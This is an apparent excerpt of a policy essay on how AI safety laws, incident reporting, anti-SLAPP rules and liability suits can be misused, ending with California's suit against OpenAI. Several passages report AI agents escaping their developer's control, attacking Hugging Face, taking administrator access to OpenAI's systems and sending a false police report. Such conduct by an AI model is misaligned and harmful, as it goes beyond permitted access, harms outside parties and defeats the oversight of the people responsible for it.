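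Judges have good reasons to be cautious here. They know little about warfare, and soldiers may die if they wrongly block a security measure, whereas a company that wrongly loses a contract can usually recover. Judge Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on national security.

Judicial deference makes pretext hard to catch. A deferential court asks whether the official's reason is plausible, and anyone inventing a reason will choose a plausible one. "We can't be sure this model will do what we ask" is true of every AI model on the market. If a court accepts that reason as sufficient, an official can use it against any AI company at any time. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. Her description is accurate, but it also applies to OpenAI's and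 Google's models.

Secrecy interferes most with comparing how the agency treats different companies, but that comparison does not require public evidence. A judge could read the test results in private, or an inspector from outside the agency could confirm that every model above a given score had received the same treatment.

A safety law could also specify how much courts should defer to the agency. It could leave technical judgments about a model's abilities largely to the agency, while requiring judges to decide for themselves whether the company had notice, whether the order goes further than the stated risk justifies, and whether similar models faced similar limits. Judges don't need expertise in warfare to answer those questions. The Senate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models needs such a provision more than most laws do, because the government could describe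 almost every order under it as a matter of national security.

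## Incident reporting duties and how they can be misused

An official who wants to act against an AI company needs facts about its models, and usually only the company has them. Reporting duties give the state some of those facts, ideally before a similar incident happens again. But an employee who writes an incident report may be creating evidence for a case against the company. The California Attorney General's complaint against OpenAI cites the company's own admission of more than 80 losses of control as a sign that the known attacks "may just be the tip of the iceberg".

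The complaint also alleges that OpenAI disclosed too little, answering subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Lawyers at another AI company could take this as a reason to report everything or to report no more than the law requires.

### From discovery to the state's files

SB 53 gives a developer 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The report can be very short. AGORA's copy of the statute lists four items: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Large developers must also send the office summaries of their assessments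 of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

The office must review each developer's report, and then it or the attorney general may send the report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government. A report that Anthropic filed in Sacramento in spring 2026 could therefore have reached the Pentagon while the two were fighting in court. SB 53 requires officials to "strongly consider" trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security before sharing a report. It does not require them to consider whether the recipient wants to punish the company. Its reporting section also lacks a limited-use clause, which would prohibit listed non-safety uses of the information, such as punishing the company that reported it.

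| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, Article 55 | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Harm from a catastrophic risk; injury or death from stolen model weights or loss of control; some deception by the model | Critical safety incidents, with the same definition of catastrophic risk | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | The same list, for high-risk AI systems |
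| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code of Practice | 15 days at most; 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Who receives it | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office, and national authorities where appropriate | National market surveillance authority |
| In force | Since January 1, 2026 | From January 1, 2027 | Since August 2, 2025 | Tied to the Act's high-risk rules |

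New York's three-day reporting deadline was among the most contentious points in the negotiations, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. A company reporting that quickly will get some things wrong, and an official could later call those mistakes false statements. California reduces this risk by letting developers file an amended report, and Article 73 allows an initial report to be incomplete. According to Morrison Foerster's list, a New York report contains the same four items as a California report.

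The EU's trigger is the broadest. It covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", and the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, includes cases where a doctor relies on a system's faulty reading of a scan. A broad trigger catches more accidents, but almost every large company will have failed to report something, and an official could use that failure as a pretext to act against any of them.

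California's reporting trigger for stolen model weights is too narrow. Under SB 53, a developer must report the theft of a model's weights only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a frontier model without the developer having to report it. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice must report a theft of weights within five days.

Both European duties come with confidentiality rules. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets and to ask only for data they strictly need. It restricts how officials disclose the data much more than how they use it, and the Commission can fine the same companies that report to it. Article 73, which covers only high-risk systems, was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for those systems, in some cases until August 2028.

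Nobody outside the state government can tell how many incident reports California has received. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the first yearly summary is due on January 1, 2027, according to the California Office of Emergency Services' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. The state has not announced a penalty for a late or missing report. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) notes that Illinois has also adopted incident-reporting rules, but they are too new to have a track record.

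The July attack on Hugging Face, the best-known incident so far, did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to California (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The attorney general opened an investigation in September and then subpoenaed OpenAI (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). OpenAI itself had asked the state in August to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi (2026) also concludes that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. If California lowers the threshold, the state will hold more sensitive material, and the rules on what officials may do with it will matter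 more.

### Reports that reach intelligence services

Cybersecurity law has had reporting duties for longer than AI law, and China's rules show how such duties could be misused. Since September 2021, companies that sell network products in China have had to report security flaws in them to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days of discovery. The rules also restrict publishing a flaw before a fix exists and sharing unpublished details abroad with anyone except the product's maker. The ministry therefore learns of many flaws while attackers can still exploit them.

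In a 2023 report for the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso found that the organizations with access to reported flaws included part of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. Microsoft had written in 2022 that a rise in attacks by China-based groups using previously unknown flaws probably reflected the new rules. Microsoft's conclusion is an inference from timing, since nobody has published a case that traces a reported flaw from the ministry to a particular attack. Even so, the intelligence service's access to reported flaws is documented well enough to be alarming.

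In late 2021 an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a severe flaw in Log4j, free software that runs on servers all over the world, and reported it to the foundation that maintains the software, as security researchers are supposed to do. The ministry punished Alibaba Cloud for not promptly reporting the flaw to the ministry as well, suspending a cybersecurity partnership with the company for six months.

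The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of connected products to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. In October 2023, more than 50 security experts signed an open letter against the draft. They argued that dozens of government agencies would gain access to a running list of unpatched flaws, which spies could misuse and criminals could steal. They also argued that researchers would become more reluctant to report flaws. They wanted a ban on using the reports for intelligence, surveillance or attack, and a reporting deadline that started only once a fix was available.

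The final law partly addressed the experts' concerns. It lets the national team that receives a report delay passing it to other countries on security grounds, and it says that notifying does not by itself increase a company's liability. The duty has applied only since September 11, 2026, so there is little evidence yet on whether the experts were right. The rule's supporters also have a point, because a hospital with the vulnerable product would want to know that day.

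AI incident reports could be useful to spies, because a good account of how a model escaped its controls may also explain how to make it happen again. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a government clearinghouse for reports on AI systems that companies use internally, but warns that officials could use it to monitor the companies' capabilities, force cooperation with intelligence services, demand backdoors, or retaliate against a company that had lost political favor. Mehta adds that a hostile government could inherit a voluntary system and would not need to change its structure.

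Mehta's safeguards include a legal limit on what officials may use the data for, with penalties for violations. Reports would leave out model weights and users' data, courts could review important decisions, and the system would expire unless the legislature renewed it. Mehta says these measures would reduce the risk but not eliminate it. Two of the proposal's design choices would increase it. The reports would include transcripts and "exploit traces", which are just what an intelligence service would want. Mehta also gives the Bureau of Industry and Security as an example of a US agency that could receive them. The Bureau administers export controls for the Commerce Department, which sent Anthropic the letter of June 12. SB 53's four-item form would contain much less information useful to either a spy or a safety engineer.

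### Extortion with a complaint form

In November 2023 the ransomware group ALPHV, or BlackCat, said it had stolen data from MeridianLink, a California company that sells software to banks and credit unions. When MeridianLink did not pay, the group filed a complaint with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and posted a screenshot. It accused MeridianLink of failing to disclose the attack within the four business days required by a new SEC rule.

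The complaint was wrong on the law. The rule did not apply to most companies until December 18, and the four-day reporting period starts when the company decides that an incident is material to investors, not when the break-in happens. MeridianLink said it had contained the incident and had found no evidence of access to its main production systems. The SEC took no public action against MeridianLink. The tactic still takes almost no effort to try, and it is more frightening when the victim has actually missed a deadline.

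An attacker who broke into an AI company could demand payment for not reporting the break-in, and so could a former contractor or a rival who knew about it. California and New York both accept incident reports from the public. California's SB 53 has a small safeguard, because the Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. It would help if regulators treated an outsider's report as a tip and started the company's reporting deadline only when the company itself had enough information to recognize the incident. An office that knows a complaint came from an extortionist should tell the police, but it can't discard the complaint, because the company may still have missed a deadline.

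### Prosecuting people outside the company

Turkey's cybersecurity law of March 2025 shows the danger of answering MeridianLink's problem by punishing false reports. The law sets a prison term of two to five years for people who knowingly make a false claim of a data leak in order to cause anxiety, fear or panic, or to target an institution or person. Parliament added the knowledge requirement after critics attacked an earlier draft.

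An offence of false reporting should require knowledge that the report was false, but that requirement won't always protect a journalist or researcher in time. A reporter who finds a file of identity numbers for sale online can rarely prove where it came from, because the institution that supposedly lost the data holds the server logs. That institution also has the strongest reason to deny the leak. Police can act on its denial and leave the question of what the reporter knew for trial, as Nigerian police did under the country's cyberstalking law. Missouri's governor called a reporter a hacker over a real leak.

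Outsiders matter even more in AI, because Hugging Face, not OpenAI's monitoring, discovered the July attack. According to the complaint, OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it, days later. A law that made it risky to wrongly accuse an AI company would have given Hugging Face a reason to wait until it was certain. The better rule is a safe harbor, under which anyone who reports a suspected incident to the responsible office in good faith faces no legal penalty for doing so. It should exclude people who demand money or knowingly invent evidence.

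### Punishing the companies that report most

Companies differ in how hard they look for incidents, so the number they report is a poor guide to how dangerous they are. In a 1996 study of eight hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that better-led nursing teams had higher recorded rates of medication errors, the opposite of what she had expected. Her explanation was that their nurses felt safe admitting mistakes. An official who ranked those units by reported errors would have punished the better-led teams.

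Denmark provides more direct evidence that fear of punishment suppresses reports. A 2001 law made reports from pilots and air traffic controllers confidential and protected them from punishment if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases of gross negligence or substance abuse. Reports from air traffic controllers rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year, an increase too large to be explained by more incidents. The law also provided for fines for failing to report and for breaching confidentiality, so immunity can't account for the whole increase. But the law is a useful precedent for AI because it shows that a mandatory reporting system can protect the people who use it.

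In October 2024 the SEC announced penalties totaling nearly $7 million against four technology companies affected by the SolarWinds hack, in which attackers hid malicious code in widely used software. The SEC said the companies had played down the damage. One of them, Mimecast, had disclosed its breach, but the SEC said it left out important details, including what kind of source code the hackers had taken. Two of the five commissioners dissented, arguing that the SEC was second-guessing the companies over details that did not matter to investors. The SEC was right that a disclosure can mislead, but a company that discloses a breach gives the regulator statements to challenge, which exposes it to a risk that a company avoids if it successfully hides its breach.

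Some companies hide breaches. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, concealed a 2016 theft of data on 57 million people while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating an earlier breach. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign nondisclosure agreements. New management revealed the theft a year later, and a jury convicted Sullivan in 2022. A law that protects companies that report incidents therefore also needs serious penalties for concealment. New York's RAISE Act allows penalties for failing to report and for false statements, but only the state can seek them because the Act creates no private right of action, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*.

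### How NASA keeps reports away from the regulator

US aviation solved part of this problem in the 1970s. On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching an airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a way to warn TWA's.

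The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program in 1975. Pilots distrusted it, because the FAA could also suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA handed the reports to NASA, which knows a great deal about aircraft and has no power to punish a pilot. The system now works like this:

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or other aviation worker sends NASA an account of a mistake or hazard, with contact details on a separate strip.
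2. Analysts read the report and can call the reporter with questions. If there is an urgent danger, NASA alerts the FAA or others without identifying the reporter.
3. NASA stamps the strip with the date and returns it, keeping no copy. The strip is the reporter's proof of having filed.
4. NASA removes names and other identifying details and puts many of the reports in a public database.

FAA regulations forbid the agency to use reports submitted to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System as evidence against the reporter, except when they concern accidents or crimes. NASA forwards reports of accidents and crimes to the authorities without removing names.

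Even with this immunity, the FAA can investigate a violation it learns about some other way and record a finding against the pilot. It will waive the fine or suspension if the violation was inadvertent; it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence; the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years; and the pilot sent the report within ten days of the violation or of learning about it.

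Pilots want the waiver because the FAA might find out about the incident anyway, from radar or a controller. An AI company whose internal tests nobody else can see has much less reason to want immunity. A reporting system for AI would therefore need an independent way to detect incidents, such as inspections or reports from employees.

Removing names also works much better for pilots than it would for AI companies. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but only a handful of companies train frontier models, so a description of the model may be enough to identify the developer. NASA's experience supports having separate bodies receive reports and enforce the rules more strongly than it supports anonymity. California partly separates these roles. Its Office of Emergency Services receives reports and its attorney general sues, but the office can pass every report to the attorney general.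 In the EU, reports go to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, and the Commission imposes the fines.

### Limited-use clauses in US cyber law

A state that can't hide who filed a report can still restrict what officials do with it. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) has the most developed restrictions of this kind in US cyber law. It requires companies in sectors such as energy and health care to report serious cyberattacks to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours, and ransom payments within 24 hours.

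CIRCIA lets federal agencies use incident reports only for listed purposes, such as responding to a cyber threat, preventing death or serious economic harm, and prosecuting certain crimes. A federal, state or local regulator may not take enforcement action based on information it got solely through a report to CISA, unless it accepts reports to CISA as satisfying its own reporting rule. The reports are exempt from public records laws, and neither a private plaintiff nor a regulator can use them as evidence in court.

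These clauses protect the report but not the event it describes, so a regulator that learns of the event from a customer, a newspaper or its own subpoena can still act on it. If SB 53 had had a similar clause, California could still have sued OpenAI, because the attack was public and the company made its admission about the 80 incidents to the attorney general's office, apparently during the investigation. CIRCIA also lets CISA give prosecutors and regulators the answers it obtains when it has to subpoena a company that failed to report.

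The word "solely" weakens the clause, because an official who reads a report will know which documents to demand and can then say that the case rests on those documents rather than the report. A stronger clause would make the agency show that it had a reason to investigate that was independent of the report. Prosecutors in the United States already face a similar burden when they charge a witness who testified under a grant of immunity.

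CIRCIA's protections are largely untested because companies have no duty to report until final rules take effect. CISA proposed rules in April 2024, missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version, and moved its target to May 2026. The case for the protections therefore rests on their design and on the record in aviation.

A California clause also couldn't control what the Pentagon does with a report once it arrives, so it would have to forbid state officials to send an identifiable report to a federal agency except to deal with the danger it describes. Both SB 53 and the RAISE Act allow a federal reporting scheme to substitute for the state's, as Davis Polk notes of the New York law. Before approving a federal scheme, the states should check whether it has protections like CIRCIA's. Otherwise, developers that choose it could lose whatever protection the states have given them.

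### Confidentiality and public accountability

The main objection to this secrecy is that it protects companies from embarrassment they deserve. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports California's allegation that OpenAI withheld details about "the full universe of incidents known to the company". People whose servers an AI agent might attack have a fair claim to know how often a company has lost control of its agents. Secrecy also makes government favoritism harder to spot, as with the secret federal testing threshold.

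Some secrecy is still necessary. California already keeps telephone outage reports confidential when phone companies send them to the same Office of Emergency Services. Cal OES's *SB 670 Bill and Leg History* quotes federal regulators' reasoning that hostile parties could use the data to attack the networks. That reasoning supports keeping technical details confidential, though less strongly once the company has repaired the flaw. It doesn't support concealing the fact that an incident happened.

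Delayed publication fits that reasoning best. A law could require the office to publish a short account of each incident after, say, 90 days, leaving out instructions that would help an attacker. Exceptions could be modeled on the SEC's disclosure rule, which lets a company delay telling investors about a cyberattack only if the US attorney general determines in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The first delay can last no more than 30 days. An AI rule could copy that time limit but give the decision to someone other than the official who might bring a case.

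Aggregate reports are safer but give the public much less information. SB 53 requires California to send the legislature and the governor an anonymized summary each year. If only two or three incidents qualify, readers will probably guess which companies were involved, and a summary vague enough to prevent this won't help anyone avoid the next incident. The summary would be more useful if it also covered how officials handled the reports: how many they received, how many they sent to other agencies and how many led to an investigation.

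Recording every access to a report would make officials easier to check. SB 53 limits access to the summaries on internal use to staff with a specific need to know, but its reporting section doesn't require an outside audit. Mehta proposes published reports on officials' access and an oversight board with seats for AI companies and civil society. Logging access is the better idea because it costs little and could show, for example, that somebody in the governor's office had opened a critic's file. Company seats on the board would help detect retaliation but also let companies watch investigations of their rivals.

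Whistleblowers are the main check on a company that reports nothing. SB 53 forbids retaliation against protected employees who report catastrophic risks, and it requires anonymous reporting channels and notice of employees' rights, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The final text protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticizes the late amendments that narrowed the protection. An engineer on another team who noticed AI agents leaving the test environment would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of lawbreaking.

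Because a dangerous test may be legal, Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argued in *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report* that the law should protect people who report a risk to public safety even if the company has violated neither the law nor its own policies. They pointed out that if protection depended on a breach of company policy, companies would have a reason to write weak policies. SB 53 did not adopt that condition. The remaining problem is that it does not protect all employees and contractors, and extending it to them would be a simple fix.

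Employees also need protection from the government that receives their reports. SB 53 lets California send a whistleblower's report to the federal government on the same terms as a company's report, so an employee who reports a danger to the state cannot be sure which federal officials will read it.

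## Lawsuits as harassment, and liability rules for AI

A company can sue a researcher or former employee in retaliation for criticism, without any official's help. Even a weak suit can burden the critic with cost and delay, and one brought for that purpose is called a SLAPP, or strategic lawsuit against public participation. Laws that let people sue AI developers can create the reverse problem if claimants use weak cases to extract money or political concessions.

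### Why a defendant who expects to win may settle

Suppose a nonprofit reports that an AI company skipped some of its safety tests, and the company sues for libel. The nonprofit's lawyers think it has a 95 percent chance of winning. Defending the suit through trial would cost $300,000, and in the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers even if it wins. If the nonprofit lost, it would also owe $400,000 in damages. The expected cost of fighting the suit is therefore $300,000 plus 5 percent of $400,000, or $320,000.

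The company offers to drop the case if the nonprofit retracts the report, which would cost the nonprofit about $100,000 in lost donations. Retracting saves it $220,000, even though it would almost certainly have won the case.

The company would spend perhaps $300,000 to win an average of $20,000, so it would be irrational to sue just for the damages. The suit makes sense if the company badly wants the report to disappear, or expects the nonprofit to give in early. A suit that costs far more than any realistic award therefore shows one sign of a SLAPP, though people also sue at a loss to clear their names.

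George Pring and Penelope Canan, the University of Denver professors who coined the term "SLAPP" (strategic lawsuit against public participation) in the 1980s, found that most defendants in the cases they studied won, but the cases took about three years on average.

### Suits against journalists in Europe

When a car bomb killed the Maltese journalist Daphne Caruana Galizia in October 2017, she was facing more than 40 libel suits. One businessman had filed 19 of them that year. A government minister and his aide had persuaded a court to freeze about €47,000 of her money while their claims were pending. Maltese law let the suits continue against her heirs, so her family had to defend her reporting.

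The Coalition Against SLAPPs in Europe (CASE), a network of press freedom and civil society groups, has documented 1,303 such suits since 2010, including 167 from 2024 (summarized by NUNS, a Serbian journalists' association, in its *2025 Report*). The cases come from 43 countries (Blueprint for Free Speech, *CASE Report 2025*). The Daphne Caruana Galizia Foundation compiles the list, using a method and an initial data set from the Amsterdam Law Clinics. Member organizations and national experts send in many of the cases (CASE, *A 2024 Report on SLAPPs in Europe*, 2024).

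CASE's count is useful, but it is weak evidence that SLAPPs are increasing. CASE found 166 suits from 2023 and 167 from 2024. Its total grew by 254 in a year, but 87 of those were cases from earlier years that researchers had only just added. The list omits critics who retracted after a lawyer's letter. It may also include suits that aren't SLAPPs, because groups that campaign against SLAPPs decide what counts as one, sometimes before a court has judged the claim.

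Businesses brought 42.5 percent of the suits that CASE documented from 2010 to 2023, and politicians brought 35.5 percent, according to the Council of Europe's *SLAPPs and other Legal Threats Against Academics*. Most of the targets were individuals. About a fifth of the cases were criminal, as were the libel prosecutions in the Philippines.

### How anti-SLAPP laws work

California's anti-SLAPP law dates from 1992 and has been a model for many other states. The procedure has four main steps:

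1. The defendant asks the court to strike the claim, normally within 60 days of receiving it, and shows that it arises from speech or petitioning on a public issue.
2. The request pauses discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents and testimony, unless the judge allows a specific exception.
3. The claimant must produce enough evidence to show a probability of winning.
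4. If the claimant fails, the judge strikes the claim and orders the claimant to pay the defendant's legal fees.

Suppose the motion to strike costs $40,000 and has a 90 percent chance of success. If it succeeds, the company repays the $40,000. If it fails, the nonprofit also has to pay for a trial, which it has an even chance of losing. These steps therefore reduce the expected cost of fighting from $320,000 to $54,000, which is less than the cost of retracting. A group with $200,000 in the bank might still retract, because in the worst case it would owe $740,000.

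There are few good measurements of these laws' effects in US states. CASE (2025) noted in December that First Amendment Watch, a project at New York University, was building the first national database of alleged SLAPPs. Without counts from before and after each state passed its law, nobody can say how many suits the laws deterred.

Claimants may choose a court to avoid a law that lets defendants seek early dismissal. In 2019 Devin Nunes, then a congressman from California, sued Twitter, a California company, in Virginia, where defendants had no early motion comparable to California's. He may have had other reasons, but avoiding California's law was an obvious advantage.

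Companies can misuse anti-SLAPP laws too. Texas's 2011 statute was so broad that defendants invoked it in ordinary business disputes, including cases about stolen trade secrets, and the resulting appeals delayed legitimate claims. The legislature narrowed the law in 2019.

The EU adopted an anti-SLAPP directive in April 2024. It requires member states to let courts dismiss manifestly unfounded claims early, make claimants put up money for the defendant's costs, and penalize abusive claimants. It has no direct equivalent of California's pause on discovery, but this matters less in Europe because most courts there allow much less discovery.

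The directive covers only civil cases with a cross-border element. CASE classed 9.4 percent of its cases as cross-border, although its definition may differ from the directive's. A country that did only what the directive requires would probably leave most SLAPP targets without the new protections.

Member states had until May 2026 to carry out the directive. Malta had acted in 2024, but Austria still had only a draft bill at the end of November 2026, according to Komarova's *Austria* (2026). The Austrian draft goes beyond the minimum by covering domestic suits, but press freedom groups asked the government to add tougher penalties and protection in criminal cases. The International Bar Association's *Freedom of expression* reports that a 2023 law in England and Wales covers only suits connected with economic crime, and that two private members' bills would go further.

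A SLAPP can be based on laws other than libel. In EUalive's *Europe's anti-SLAPP law meets a lawsuit in disguise*, Antoinette Nikolova, who directs a media watchdog, describes a suit in Brussels that uses ordinary corporate law to try to get a watchdog dissolved. A judge who looks only at the type of claim could easily miss the suit's purpose.

### When chatbots defame people

Chatbots invent facts about real people, and some of those inventions are vile. The people they describe may have a strong case for compensation, but a complaint may also give them influence over what the chatbot says about politics.

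*Walters v. OpenAI* was an early lawsuit over a false AI statement that did little harm. In 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit involving a gun-rights group, and it falsely answered that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled the group's money. The journalist soon found that this was false and never published it. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. It held that a reasonable reader would not have taken the answer as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings. It also held that Walters had not shown OpenAI was at fault and had suffered no damages.

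The lack of damages is the most convincing of these reasons. If a general warning were always enough, a company could avoid liability for any falsehood by printing one under the chat box. Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, has a better claim of injury. It sued Google in 2025, saying that customers had canceled contracts after Google's AI search summaries falsely reported that the state was suing Wolf River.

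Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025 because its chatbot had said he took part in the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. He said he had told Meta about the error months earlier and that the chatbot had kept making similar claims. A lawsuit like this is much stronger when the statements continue after a warning, because the company can no longer say it didn't know about them. Meta settled in August and took Starbuck on as an adviser on ideological and political bias.

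The false statement was a real injury, but the advisory role was a strange remedy, because correcting a claim about one man's whereabouts doesn't require his advice on politics. The public terms don't show whether Meta thought the advice would be useful or wanted to please an administration that had just ordered federal agencies to avoid "woke" AI.

In October 2025 Starbuck sued Google for $15 million, alleging that its models had generated false claims that he had committed sexual crimes and had cited invented sources. Google replied that all language models make such errors and that a determined user can prompt them into giving misleading answers. The important facts are who saw the answers, whether ordinary questions produced them, and what Google did after Starbuck complained.

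The same month, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee complained to Google that its model Gemma had invented a rape allegation against her and supplied links that did not support it. She called this defamation and part of a pattern of bias against conservatives. Within days Google removed Gemma from AI Studio, its website for trying out models, saying it had never meant the model to answer consumers' factual questions. Developers could still use Gemma by other means.

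Blackburn had been badly wronged, and Google had a sensible reason to keep a small, error-prone model away from the public. But as a senator she also had a say over laws that affect Google, and the company acted before any court had considered her complaint. Testing her claim of bias, unlike her claim of defamation, would require asking Gemma the same questions about many politicians of both parties and comparing the errors. If the errors were equally damaging to both parties, the remedy would be to make the model more accurate, not to adjust its politics.

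### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

In 2025, OpenAI itself sent subpoenas, which are legal demands for documents or testimony, to at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. At the time, it was defending a suit by Elon Musk, one of its founders, over its plan to restructure as a more conventional company.

One recipient was Encode, a small group that supported California's SB 53. Its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy came to his home with a subpoena in August, while the bill was before the legislature. OpenAI wanted his private communications about SB 53, among other things. It also asked another group, the Midas Project, for records of its contacts with journalists, congressional offices and former OpenAI employees about the restructuring.

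Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that several groups opposed the restructuring soon after Musk sued and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding them. Kwon considered a subpoena a normal step because Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's position. Encode and the Midas Project both said that Musk did not fund them.

OpenAI's explanation accounts for the questions about Musk's money but not for the demand for Calvin's messages about a safety bill, which had no obvious bearing on Musk's claims. Joshua Achiam, a senior OpenAI employee, said publicly that the subpoenas didn't "seem great". The demands might have come from lawyers who habitually ask for too much, but a three-person nonprofit still has to hire its own lawyer.

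An anti-SLAPP motion would not have helped these groups, because OpenAI had not sued them and there was no claim to strike. US courts give some protection to advocacy groups' private records. In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court stopped the state from forcing the NAACP to reveal its members. For groups outside a lawsuit, legislatures could require anyone who demands records of their lobbying or press contacts to first show a judge why the case needs them, and to pay the group's costs if the demand was excessive.

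### Who can sue, and what they must prove

A law on AI liability has to settle four questions, and every answer has drawbacks: who may sue, whether developers are liable only if they were careless, how courts calculate damages, and whether some conduct earns protection from suits.

| Rule | How someone could misuse it | What lawmakers give up without it |
|---|---|---|
| Private right of action, which lets private parties sue over a breach of the statute | Lawyers file weak cases in bulk and collect settlements | Victims depend on one public office's budget and politics |
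| Strict liability, which applies even to careful developers | Claimants can threaten a developer that took every known precaution | Victims must find the careless decision inside the company |
| Statutory damages, a fixed sum per violation | Small errors multiply across millions of users | Victims get little for harm that is real but hard to price |
| Safe harbor, which protects conduct that meets stated conditions | Developers lobby for easy conditions and then hide behind them | Careful companies face the same suits as careless ones |

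The private right of action in California's Unfair Competition Law once let anyone sue on the public's behalf without having lost anything. In the early 2000s the Trevor Law Group, a law firm, abused it by suing large numbers of auto repair shops and restaurants, often over minor violations, and pressing them to settle. Voters changed the law in 2004 so that private claimants must have lost money or property.

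In November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites AI agents that got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. The groups want an injunction halting further development, according to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They are not demanding cash, as the Trevor Law Group did. They must show a loss of their own, and the California Supreme Court held in 2023 that an organization can do so if it diverted staff time to respond to the unlawful conduct. If courts apply that ruling generously, almost any advocacy group could qualify.

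Leaving enforcement entirely to officials also has problems, as two laws on fingerprints and face scans show. Illinois passed one in 2008 that lets people sue for fixed damages of $1,000 or $5,000 per violation. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that each scan was a separate violation, and the restaurant chain White Castle estimated that it could owe its workers $17 billion. Illinois has since limited each person to a single recovery. Texas passed a similar law in 2009 that only its attorney general can enforce. This spared businesses from mass private claims, but it left customers' rights unenforced until 2022, when an attorney general first sued under the law. That suit, against Meta, ended in a $1.4 billion settlement.

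SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act give private parties no right to sue over a missing report or a weak safety plan. That seems right, since such a breach may hurt nobody and a rival or a crank could abuse the right to sue. People who suffer damage have a stronger case for being allowed to sue. If they had to prove their losses, a small mistake could not threaten a company with ruinous damages merely because it has many users.

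Strict liability is harder to judge. It exposes careful developers to more claims, but it also leaves less to argue about. A negligence case depends on what the company knew and what it should have done, which gives a hostile claimant a reason to demand years of internal messages. Under strict liability, the main questions are whether the system caused the harm and how much harm it did.

### California v. OpenAI

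California's suit of November 16, 2026 is an ongoing test of how an official uses broad liability rules. The California Attorney General alleges that hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over about two and a half days, and that OpenAI had ignored or missed signs of their escape in the weeks before. Other agents allegedly gained administrator access to OpenAI's own systems.

According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), the state claims that OpenAI deceived the public about its safeguards, acted unfairly by testing powerful models without adequate protection, and created a public nuisance. The state wants the court to order changes, take away profits and impose a penalty of $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

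OpenAI's spokesperson said that California's suit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This claim of selective enforcement deserves a serious answer.

Much of the evidence so far points to ordinary enforcement. The attack happened and had an identifiable victim. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, a Democrat, investigated before suing, and Republican attorneys general have pursued OpenAI too. Florida's sued in June, a month before the attack, on grounds that included negligence, strict liability and nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Florida went further than California and asked the court to hold OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. Pennsylvania's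 joined a coalition demanding information about the Hugging Face attack, according to the Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. Attorneys general of both parties may be drawn to suing a famous company, but they are unlikely to share the same political grudge against it.

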